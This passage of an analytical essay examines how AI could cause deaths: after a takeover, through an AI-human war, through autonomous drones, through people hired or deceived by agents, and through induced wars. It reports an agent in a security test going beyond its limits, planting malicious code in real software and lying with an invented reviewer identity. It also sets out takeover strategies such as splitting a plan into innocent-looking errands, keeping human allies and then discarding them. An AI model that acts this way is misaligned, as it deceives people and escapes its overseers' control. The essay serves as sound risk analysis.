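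Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A lead of a few days makes almost no difference to how much a civilisation will eventually own, but it could decide which of two rivals gets most of it. Soares doubts there would be a long fight over resources, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

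They disagree more deeply about whether an AI would care about people even slightly. Soares argues that making it do so is almost as hard as aligning it fully. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. The remaining horses survive because some humans like having them around. An AI that liked people might still prefer an improved version of them, and Soares would count being replaced by that version as being killed.

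A reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little about people at 10 to 15 percent at most. The reader argued that developers who could instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. An AI with a botched version of that concern might be satisfied with crude simulations of humans who praise it all day.

Greenblatt in effect replies to this kind of doubt by listing other reasons an AI might have to keep people alive, such as payment from aliens or other powerful beings. Soares accepts that an AI might sell stored copies of human brains to aliens, but says that people who ask why it wouldn't leave them alone have something else in mind.

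Greenblatt's guess that about half of all living people would die in a takeover depends mostly on estimates of the motives of a machine that nobody has built. The estimates of the resources required rest on physics and rough arithmetic, and nobody in this exchange seriously disputes them.

### War as a failed bargain

The scenarios so far involve an AI strong enough to decide humanity's fate alone. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems with roughly human-level power, which would have to take the losses from fighting seriously. He borrows the bargaining model of war from political science, in which war is puzzling because it destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over.

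Call the whole disputed stock of resources 1. Let *p* be the AI side's chance of winning a war, and *d* the fraction of the resources that the war would destroy. The winner takes what is left, so the AI side can expect p(1 − d) from fighting and the human side (1 − p)(1 − d). A peaceful deal that gives the AI side a share *x* is better for both whenever

p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The range of deals that both sides prefer to war is exactly *d* wide, where *d* is the share of everything that war would destroy. If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of everything, both prefer any deal that gives the AI side between 0.4 and 0.6 of the total. As long as war would destroy something and the sides agree on their odds of winning, there is some deal they both prefer to war.

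Disagreement about the odds can rule out every such deal. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning. Each then expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the total from war and will accept nothing less, but together they would need 1.12, which is more than there is to share. More generally, if war destroys a fraction d, no deal can satisfy both sides when the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds the humans' estimate of it by more than d/(1 − d). When war destroys a fifth, that is 25 percentage points.

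Goldstein thinks a gap of this kind is likely. No AI has fought humanity, so there is no record to learn from, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of winning a war. The two sides may also interpret the same evidence differently. Human leaders who regard AI as a docile tool may put their chance of winning at 100 percent and see no reason to bargain.

A deal can also fail because nobody trusts it to last. If people expect AI to be far stronger in two years and to demand better terms then, they have a reason to attack now. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift in power. The AI may foresee the attack and strike first. The most obvious compromises make this worse because they also shift power. Accepting an off-switch weakens the AI, and winning the right to improve itself strengthens it.

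A war may be hard to limit once it has started. Goldstein gives each side a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does best to show restraint if it trusts the other to do the same, but total war is safer if it doesn't.

Human armies have built trust that the other side will limit fighting because both sides have civilians, cities and borders. An AI may have none of these, so it may have no civilians to protect in return for sparing ours. Goldstein's proposed remedies include capping the growth of AI capabilities and giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that fighting could stop at a border.

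The model assumes that both sides act rationally, and it doesn't apply to an AI so strong that it would lose almost nothing by fighting. Goldstein compares that case to a person stepping on an anthill. Where the model does apply, it gives a reason to doubt that machines would do all the killing, because people would be fighting too. Data centres may be in cities, as Goldstein notes, so a human attack on an AI could kill many of the people living nearby. Under the last-act rule, those deaths would count as harm done by humans, even in a war against machines.

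### Killing everyone and surviving it

An AI could kill large numbers of people by several physical means, each with different requirements. Robots and drones can kill directly, but somebody has to build, charge and repair them. An AI that hijacked existing weapons or infrastructure would only have to control them, not build them, and could do enormous damage quickly. But if it damaged the power stations, its own computers would lose power too. Industry that runs without people would remove that weakness, but it would take longer to build and be harder to hide.

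AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues from this dependence that an AI that killed everyone at once, in a society like today's, would probably doom itself. People run its power plants and replace the parts that break. Its processors last about five to seven years, and they come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever. Each step depends on a few specialised companies in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down, because engineers learn it from one another on the job.

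A clever enough AI might work all of this out alone. But it would be risking its future on those skills unless it tested them first, and people would notice an AI practising how to make chips or run a power grid. It could instead force or persuade the workers to carry on, but it would need many people in many countries to cooperate. An AI that didn't care about the long term might accept its own destruction. AI Impacts replies that such an AI would also have less reason to seize resources, but accepts that murder-suicide remains possible.

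One reader objected that the argument leaves out the AI's perspective and so misses obvious partial solutions. For example, a stock of spare processors might keep the AI running for several years. The reader still agreed that the AI would need a world fit for humans for some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

Turchin, in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, distinguishes three outcomes that people often confuse. An AI could kill everyone and itself without robots. It could also rule the world without robots by enslaving people to do the work. Only an AI that wants to kill everyone and keep ruling afterward needs an economy of machines that can maintain itself.

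In some well-known scenarios, the AI gets that economy from nanotechnology, in the form of microscopic machines that copy themselves. These would be quick to build, easy to hide, and wouldn't need human help. Many people doubt that such machines are possible, so Turchin describes a slower route without them. The AI takes control of one country with the help of human allies, builds robots there that build more robots, and attacks the rest of humanity only when it no longer needs human help.

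Turchin guesses that building the robotic economy might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. It would have to grow to a size comparable to the world economy, which would be hard to keep secret. Other countries might attack it before it was finished, and other AIs might use the time to take over countries of their own.

An AI needs some people alive until robots can replace them, which gives people temporary and only partial protection. An AI that depends on power engineers doesn't need most other people, so it could kill many of them without cutting off its own electricity. Before a robotic economy exists, the AI also has to work through human allies and employees, some of whom may do the killing for it. A catastrophe inflicted almost entirely by machines is therefore much more plausible in a world where robots already do most of the work.

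### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, led a team that studied whether AI could kill every human being, leaving aside whether it would want to. He describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The three researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change.

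Even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The warheads couldn't irradiate all the usable farmland or produce as much ash as the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team considered engineered disease a plausible threat, but one that would be hard to carry out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to reach them too.

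The team also found that ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. It concluded that industrial production of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to arrange that production without being detected by international monitoring.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

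- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on after human society had collapsed

The attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these. He adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which makes extinction an unlikely result of a plain AI failure. The last item resembles Turchin's robotic economy, although the two arguments have different starting points. The item on persuasion means that humans would probably help even if machines carried out the extinction.

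However, the study's threshold is human extinction, which a nuclear war that killed billions would not meet. The results therefore don't show that machines are unlikely to kill on a vast scale. They also don't estimate what share of the deaths machines would cause in a catastrophe that some people survive.

### The deaths so far

AI systems haven't taken over anything, so the record covers harm from accidents, bad advice and weapons. In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases of AI incidents for cases in which someone died or nearly died, and sorted them into five categories: robots, essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents.

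Robots are by far the largest category, with more than 50 incidents, but AI played a smaller role than that number suggests, because industrial robots usually follow conventional programs and human surgeons control surgical robots remotely. Well over 30 of the incidents are crashes of self-driving or partly self-driving vehicles. Most of those vehicles were Teslas, and in many cases nobody has established whether Autopilot was on. About 15 more incidents involve military uses of AI, and in almost all of those a person decided to attack.

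In the other categories, a person usually carries out the final act, so these cases fall under harm through people or deprivation. The essential services category includes a gunfire detection system linked to a police raid in which a teenager died, and an algorithm that ranked patients waiting for a liver transplant. Some drivers died after following directions from a navigation app. One family reportedly went to hospital after an AI-written guidebook led them to eat poisonous mushrooms. In two cases, people suspected that conversations with a chatbot had driven someone to suicide.

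The recorded harms that machines inflicted directly are therefore mainly road accidents, many with uncertain causes. Tuovinen, who sorted the incidents alone, calls the survey tentative and incomplete. It reflects what cars and chatbots have done under human ownership and provides very little evidence of what a hostile AI would do.

Tuovinen presented the survey in November 2025, so it doesn't include the 2026 cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, entered real computer systems without authorization. Those cases are evidence of how agents behave, not of physical harm. Data theft alone doesn't add to a count of deaths, but a break-in can injure someone if the computer runs something physical, such as a valve or a ventilator, and the agent interferes with it.

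### Drones that choose their own targets

Military drones are closer to what people imagine when they think of killer machines. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* distinguishes autonomous weapons from those that merely fly without a pilot. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and attacks it without further human intervention. With other drones, a person can steer by radio, or AI can recommend a target and an operator decides whether to fire.

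On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone chose its own target and killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, according to a New York Times investigation that Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* summarises. Operators launched it with about five others towards a petrol station, with no radio link to them. Its software most likely targeted propane tanks of a kind it had been trained to recognise, but the drone missed and exploded against the wall of a block of flats where people were sheltering. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

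Investigators found no antennas in the wreckage that could have linked the drones to an operator. Two of the drones contained a small Nvidia computer that sells for $249 and up. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia but that buyers can get it through resale markets. Much of the evidence comes from one side in the war, though it is hard to see how anyone could have piloted the drones remotely without antennas.

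Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called it the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Other claimed firsts have weaker support. Tuovinen mentions an alleged autonomous attack on people by Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya. *Pour la première fois, des drones entièrement autonomes de l'armée ukrainienne*, a French report, describes a Ukrainian test in which drones programmed to eliminate anyone or anything in a set area killed Russian soldiers. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* adds that Ukraine has tried autonomous systems against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. A former Ukrainian defence minister said those tests had killed no civilians.

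Jamming gives both armies a reason to move in this direction. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes another Russian model, the V2U, which compares its camera view with stored pictures of the terrain and so depends less on satellite navigation. Human preparation still matters when the machine makes the final choice. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and hit its target using a map that people had drawn.

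A more limited kind of automation is already routine. An operator picks the target, and software steers the drone through the last seconds of the attack, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human still decides whether to use the technology. Fully autonomous attacks are much rarer. According to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists say armies have used self-targeting drones in a few places but haven't introduced them widely.

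Whether these strikes count as machine-inflicted depends on whether the "last controlled act" is steering the weapon or choosing its target. Using steering would include every drone that software guides through its final seconds, along with the heat-seeking missiles of the 1950s, while using target choice would include only a small number of attacks. Target choice is the more useful test because it separates weapons that select their own targets from those that strike targets a person chose. By that test, a machine killed the three people in Zaporizhzhia. The drone wasn't misaligned, though, since it was attacking the kind of object its makers had trained it to attack. Under the intent rule, the people who sent it remain responsible.

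In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to discuss rules for autonomous weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The 128 countries in the convention decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement. They agreed to two more years of work. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

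The International Committee of the Red Cross wants governments to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. The Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently looking for propane tanks, so a ban on targeting people would not have covered it.

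## Harm done by people at an AI system's direction or with its help

The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia chose its own target after people had launched it. The roles can also be reversed, with a machine making the plan and a person carrying it out. The human helper has hands, a car and the neighbours' trust. But a helper can also hesitate, ask what the job is for or call the police, so an AI that relies on people takes risks that an AI with robots does not.

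### Four kinds of helper

Some helpers don't know that an AI system is directing them. A clerk might post a parcel because she got an email that seemed to come from head office but was written by an AI agent. Other people help for money, whether or not they know who is paying. An AI might also talk someone into an act they would otherwise have refused. Some people might share the AI's aim, like those who side with the machines in Critch and Tsimerman's story about the social media AI.

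These cases overlap, since a courier can be both paid and ignorant. A helper can also be ignorant of who is giving the orders or of what the act will do. The technician who opened the gas valve during the winter blackout knew that the grid controller had sent the order, but not that the gas would explode.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) compares an AI agent that hires people to the planner in a heist film, who is sometimes the only character who knows the whole plan. Krook argues that under the innocent agent principle, a hired person's guilt would probably depend on what they knew. A court can't convict the AI, because the law treats it as software, which has no guilty mind. If the people it hired didn't know about the crime and the user never asked for one, there may be nobody to convict. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm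 by machines whose behaviour their makers could not predict.

### The boundary with misuse

In misuse, the person has the harmful aim. If a terrorist gets an AI system's help with a pathogen, the result still counts as harm through people, but the system's own aims may have played no part. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse can begin with a system working exactly as intended, so the safeguards against it may differ from those against misalignment.

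Two questions help to separate the cases: whether the person would still want the harm if the AI didn't exist, and whether the AI would still be working towards it without that person. The terrorist would still want the harm, but the AI wouldn't be working towards it without him. A courier carrying a parcel he knows nothing about doesn't want the harm, but the AI would be working towards it even without him. For an ally who shares the AI's aim, the answer to both questions is yes.

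Harm is harder to classify when a chatbot encouraged the person who did it. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, told his companion chatbot that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. It replied "That's very wise" and later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Under English law, very little encouragement is enough to make someone an accessory, so a human who had written those messages would probably have been guilty too. The case is still mostly misuse, because Chail brought the plan to the chatbot and there is no sign that it had one of its own, but the chatbot seems to have strengthened his aim.

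Krook's scenarios fall on both sides of the boundary. In one, a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent goes beyond its instructions and commits a crime. In another, the user orders the crime, which is misuse. In a third, the user is anonymous and nobody knows what they intended, so an investigator couldn't tell whether the user ordered the crime.

### Why early harm might need human hands

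The argument that people would do much of the harm in an early catastrophe has three premises:

1. An AI system without a large robot workforce needs people for most physical acts.
2. People and institutions already act on what computers tell them, often without checking.
3. An AI system could therefore get enough people to act for it, by deceiving, paying or persuading them or by finding people who share its aim.

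If all three are true and an AI tries to cause harm before robots are common, people will carry out many of the final steps.

AI systems can do some physical tasks without people, such as by controlling armed drones or hijacked equipment. But people have to load and launch the drones, and hijacked equipment can do only what it was built to do. Carrying a package into a building or replacing a burnt-out transformer still takes a person.

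The second premise describes ordinary office life. A police officer who checks a driver's identity and sees an arrest warrant on the screen makes the arrest without phoning the judge, so a false entry in the database would lead to a real arrest. But officers trust the database because it is usually right and because an arrest is routine and reversible. An instruction to shoot everyone on a list would be neither routine nor reversible, so officers' willingness to act on a warrant is weak evidence that they would obey such an instruction.

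The evidence for the third premise comes from a job website, some experiments on persuasion and one alarming incident in a government laboratory's tests.

### AI agents that hire people

RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described the site as probably a gimmick and cited one offer of $100 to stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". Krook quotes another listing for someone to meet "my human David" at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

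Independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. They found that 99 of them, or 32.7 percent, had been posted through software channels rather than the ordinary web pages. People can use those channels too, so AI agents may not have posted all 99, but bursts of rapid posting and reused templates suggested automation. The tasks included creating fraudulent accounts, impersonating people, scouting locations and getting around login checks. The median pay across all tasks was $25 per worker.

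Workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as "human", including all 99 that used software channels. Workers also saw only the description of their own task, not its purpose. Under these conditions, which already exist on a public website, a worker could help cause harm without knowing it.

RentAHuman is still far from a private army for AI systems. None of the six kinds of abuse that Mehta and Deshkumar identified was violent. The tasks drew 50,953 applications, but the site listed only 37 tasks as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a worker filling the job. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, did it, sent a screenshot as proof and was never paid. The site has since advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but that figure is a better measure of how many people are looking for work than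 of how many are working for machines. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, cautions that researchers need to repeat the study on other platforms and at other times before anyone generalises about how common such abuse is.

### What the persuasion experiments compared

The best evidence on persuasion comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems and the human debaters talked separately to online participants, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The AI systems never debated the debaters, though news that AI "beat debate champions" suggests they did.

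In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
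| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the length and speed of human replies, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants were poor at noticing when a partner made things up.

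The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people from the first three experiments again in September 2026, five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation decision.

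None of this shows that an AI could persuade people to kill. Agreeing a little more with a policy requires no sacrifice, and participants donated from money they had just been given. Killing someone means overcoming a moral barrier and risking prison and perhaps one's own life. The participants had also volunteered for paid conversations with strangers, and nobody was there to tell them afterwards that they were making a mistake.

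That doesn't make the results reassuring either, because they measure the average person, and an AI looking for an assassin would need only the rare person who is already close to violence. An experiment with a few thousand ordinary volunteers can hardly measure the chance of finding one among many millions. An AI could also deceive someone into helping with a killing by persuading them only to deliver a box, which is much closer to what the experiments tested.

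### The student and the fake reviewer

In July 2026 an AI agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to persuade real people to help it, although nobody had asked it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the agent's hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent was meant to break into a simulated network, but it tried to slip malicious code into a real piece of free software on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review each other's work.

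The agent needed the software's maintainer to approve the change. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains that the agent had wrongly concluded that infecting the software would give it control of a computer in the test. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his CV, spotted the hidden code and posted a warning. The agent altered the code, argued with him and urged the maintainer to accept the change. It then used a second invented identity to claim that an independent review had found nothing wrong. It also sent malicious emails to the maintainer and another developer.

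Demir began to doubt himself when two people disagreed with him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with another AI model's help and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then rejected the change. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," Demir said in a Reuters interview carried in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*.

AISI tested the agents under unusual conditions, giving them open internet access and switching off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without exceeding its limits, though agents also misbehaved in some runs without that mistake. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, and it found no evidence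 of real harm.

In this incident, an agent that needed a human to do something tried to deceive them into it without being instructed to, which supports one part of the argument well. The incident gives weaker support to the idea that such deception would work, because the maintainer refused. But AISI adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on someone being vigilant. The refusal owed a lot to a student who had been turned down for more than 20 internships and had time to read other people's code.

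### Refusal, exposure and cheap robots

An obvious objection is that people would refuse, as the maintainer did. A common reply is that an AI can ask many people and needs only a few to agree, but asking more people also makes exposure more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI asks 500 strangers to do something plainly criminal, and that each has a 1 percent chance of agreeing and a 1 percent chance of going to the police. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 percent, and the chance that at least one goes to the police is the same.

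An AI could avoid being refused or reported by never asking for anything that looks criminal. If it splits a plan into errands, each helper sees only an errand and finds nothing to refuse or report. Ignorance is therefore the most useful of the four conditions for an AI that has to stay hidden, and pay goes naturally with it. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks with one false alarm, so crude abuse is easy to catch. A plan made of harmless-looking steps is harder to catch because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out, a filter would have to consider the steps together. The steps may also be on different websites.

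People helping the AI can defect once they learn what they are part of. Blackmail might keep some of them quiet, particularly those who have already broken the law, but it gives others a reason to confess before things get worse. A small group of well-informed allies endangers the AI more than a large group of ignorant ones, because every informed ally knows enough to expose it.

The other objection is that robots will become cheap, so an AI won't need people for long. The argument only concerns the time before that happens, but a patient AI might do no harm in that time. It could behave well while companies bought robots to save money, then act once robots were widespread. People would then do only a small share of the killing. The claim that people would do most of the early harm therefore depends on an AI that acts early, perhaps because it expects its developers to replace it or a rival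 AI to get ahead.

### Allies are useful until they aren't

An AI that depends on power engineers has to keep them alive and reasonably content, because frightened engineers may sabotage the power stations. The AI might pay its helpers well, protect their towns from attack and keep their hospitals supplied. It would also have to limit its killing elsewhere, since its helpers have relatives and would hear about the deaths in the news. After an open massacre, the AI could lose more in help than it gained from the killing. Some helpers might accept an honest offer in which the AI says it expects to end up in charge and promises to treat them better than everyone else.

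The AI's human allies can foresee that if they build robots to do their own jobs, the AI will no longer need them. A sensible ally might leave well before the last robot factory opens. The AI therefore has to lie about its plans or offer a guarantee that will still hold when it no longer needs anyone. It is hard to see who could enforce such a guarantee, although an AI that wanted allies again in the future might have some reason to keep its word.

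Once the AI no longer depends on people, it loses this particular reason to spare them. Whether it would then kill them depends on whether it cares about them even slightly, the question that divided Soares and Christiano. Machines could by then do any killing that human helpers might have refused to do. The same campaign of killing could therefore begin mostly as harm done through people and end as harm done by machines, without any change in the AI's aim.

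### When an officer approves the machine's choice

Some armies already use computers to propose people to kill, and an officer decides whether to attack them. The best-documented case is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza after October 2023. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their account in +972 Magazine in April 2024, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the account, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, and the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

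The army disputed this, telling the Guardian that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack complied with international law and the army's own rules.

The two sides disagree about how much of the decision humans made. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10 percent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were on it by mistake, and a check that the target was male would have caught almost none of them. If analysts instead examined each case independently, they made the decisions themselves and used the list as a starting point.

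In a last-act count, these deaths are harm through people on either account, because a person authorised each attack with a machine's help. That classification is less secure if the last controlled act means choosing the target, the test that made the Zaporizhzhia strike machine-inflicted, because an officer who approves every name chooses very little. However, nothing suggests that Lavender was misaligned. The army wanted to kill militants and the software supplied names, so the aim was human throughout, and people are responsible under the intent rule.

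Requiring a human signature therefore doesn't ensure that a human decides. The officer needs enough time, evidence and freedom to reject a name, and some chance of noticing a mistake. We would learn much more about who chose the targets from records of how often officers rejected Lavender's suggestions, and why, than from knowing that somebody approved them.

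## Wars between people that AI sets off

AI could help to start a war between states, as well as choose targets for officers to approve in wars that people have already started. In such an induced conflict, governments and armies have their own reasons to kill, such as defence, revenge or fear of a rival. Nobody has to obey a machine, and the AI may be working exactly as its owners want.

AI could set off a war between people in four main ways. A warning system might mistake something harmless for an attack. Automated forces might escalate a clash before leaders can stop it. A government might attack because a rival is about to gain decisive power from AI. Or an AI might deliberately set people against each other.

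### A false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It soon reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board.

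Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He later told David Hoffman of the Washington Post that people don't start a war with only five missiles, though in other interviews he said he had never been sure. Ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as rocket flames.

The computer was not AI in the modern sense, but an AI system could start a war through the same steps. Sensors record something odd, and software labels it an attack. An officer passes the warning on, and a leader has perhaps ten minutes to decide whether to fire before the missiles land. A person makes the last decision, unlike in Love's story of the reactor meltdown, where the machine launches by itself. The officer can prevent a launch by doubting the warning, as Petrov did. A second sensor that shows an empty sky can also prevent one, as can a leader who waits for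 proof because the country's submarines could still retaliate after a real attack.

An example with made-up figures shows why it is reasonable to doubt a satellite alarm. Suppose a surprise attack comes on one night in 100,000, and the satellites detect 99 percent of real attacks but raise a false alarm on one night in 10,000. A million nights would then include about 10 real attacks and 100 false alarms, so only about 9 percent of alarms would be real. If ground radar also detects 99 percent of attacks but shows nothing, the chance of a real attack falls to about 1 in 1,000. If the radar shows missiles too, and gives a false alarm only once in 1,000 checks, the chance rises to 99 percent.

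The radar is only this useful if its mistakes are independent of the satellites' mistakes. If one AI system interprets both, the same error could appear on both screens, and the officer would take it for confirmation. An AI might also add a fluent explanation that makes a false alarm harder to doubt. But a better system might have recognised the sunlight on the clouds and not sent Petrov a false alarm. AI could make this route to war either more or less likely.

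### Forces that react faster than leaders

Two hostile navies could let their drones return fire without human approval. If one drone misidentified a collision as an attack and fired, the other navy's software could fire back at nearby ships, and the first navy's software could then strike the other navy's port. If each response took 30 seconds, there would be 20 responses in the ten minutes a leader might need to find out what happened. Hundreds of sailors may be dead by then, and the leader would have to decide how to answer a real attack that no person ordered.

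In the opening minutes of the war, software makes the last decision, so the last-act rule counts those deaths as machine-inflicted. If the leaders then carry on fighting, the later deaths count as induced conflict. In Critch and Tsimerman's drone story, the leaders never regain control, so almost all the deaths count as machine-inflicted.

Something similar happened in finance on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive American share prices down by several percent within minutes. Most prices recovered soon afterwards. According to the regulators' report, the exchange's software paused trading in a heavily sold futures contract for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to rise.

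No authority can pause two opposing armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading. Governments can build delays into their military software, require a person's approval before it attacks certain targets, and keep a hotline open so that one leader can tell another that a strike was a mistake. But a fleet that waits ten seconds may lose to one that doesn't, which gives each side a reason to remove the delay. The hotline also works only if the other leader believes the explanation.

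### Attacking before a rival gets too far ahead

A government could go to war over an AI that doesn't exist yet. Suppose two states are equally strong, but the first expects to have AI in two years that will let it design weapons far faster than anyone else. The second fears that it will then have to give in to any demand. The first promises not to abuse its advantage, but nobody could enforce the promise. The second bombs the first's data centres while it still can, the first retaliates, and the fighting spreads.

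The political scientist James Fearon called this a commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Goldstein's bargaining model, used earlier for a war between AI and humanity, shows how it works. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake and each side is equally likely to win, the threatened state can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the total from fighting now. If its chance of winning will fall to 5 percent in two years, it could expect only 0.04 from fighting then, and its rival could force it to accept little more than that. Both sides would do better with a permanent deal that gives the threatened state 0.45 than by fighting now, but the rival will have no reason to honour the deal later.

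Fast progress in AI makes this problem worse. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to hit back after an attack, and a government may fear that AI will soon help an enemy find the submarines it would use to do so. Each side also knows less about the other when new technology arrives in secret every month, so a state may start a war to prevent a breakthrough that was never going to happen. Leaders who expect to benefit personally, or who see any sharing of control as a national humiliation, may reject settlements that would be good for their people.

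People make the final decision to go to war, and they have plenty of time compared with Petrov's superiors. War can be avoided if inspectors show that the rival is not as far ahead as the government feared. It can also be avoided if the leading state gives others a real share of control over its AI, because a promise of money would be worth little to a country that couldn't defend it. AI might help with inspections and negotiations if both sides trusted it. A lasting slowdown of AI development would give governments more time to reach a deal, but a short pause could backfire if one state used it to work in secret or if progress suddenly sped up afterwards.

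Past cases give some reason to think that governments would hesitate to attack a country that leads in AI. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before China had tested a bomb, and decided against it. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the leading country had nuclear weapons, a state that attacked it would risk immediate destruction to avoid a future danger. It would probably try sabotage first, though that could lead to the same war.

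Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born AI researcher, imagined an earlier version of this conflict in *The Artilect War* (2005). "Artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect vastly superior to the human mind. He divides humanity into Cosmists, who want to build such machines, and Terrans, who think the risk of extinction is too great. As the machines come closer to being built, some Terrans decide that they must kill the Cosmists to prevent it. The Cosmists expect this and prepare to strike first. De Garis expected the war late this century and thought it would kill billions.

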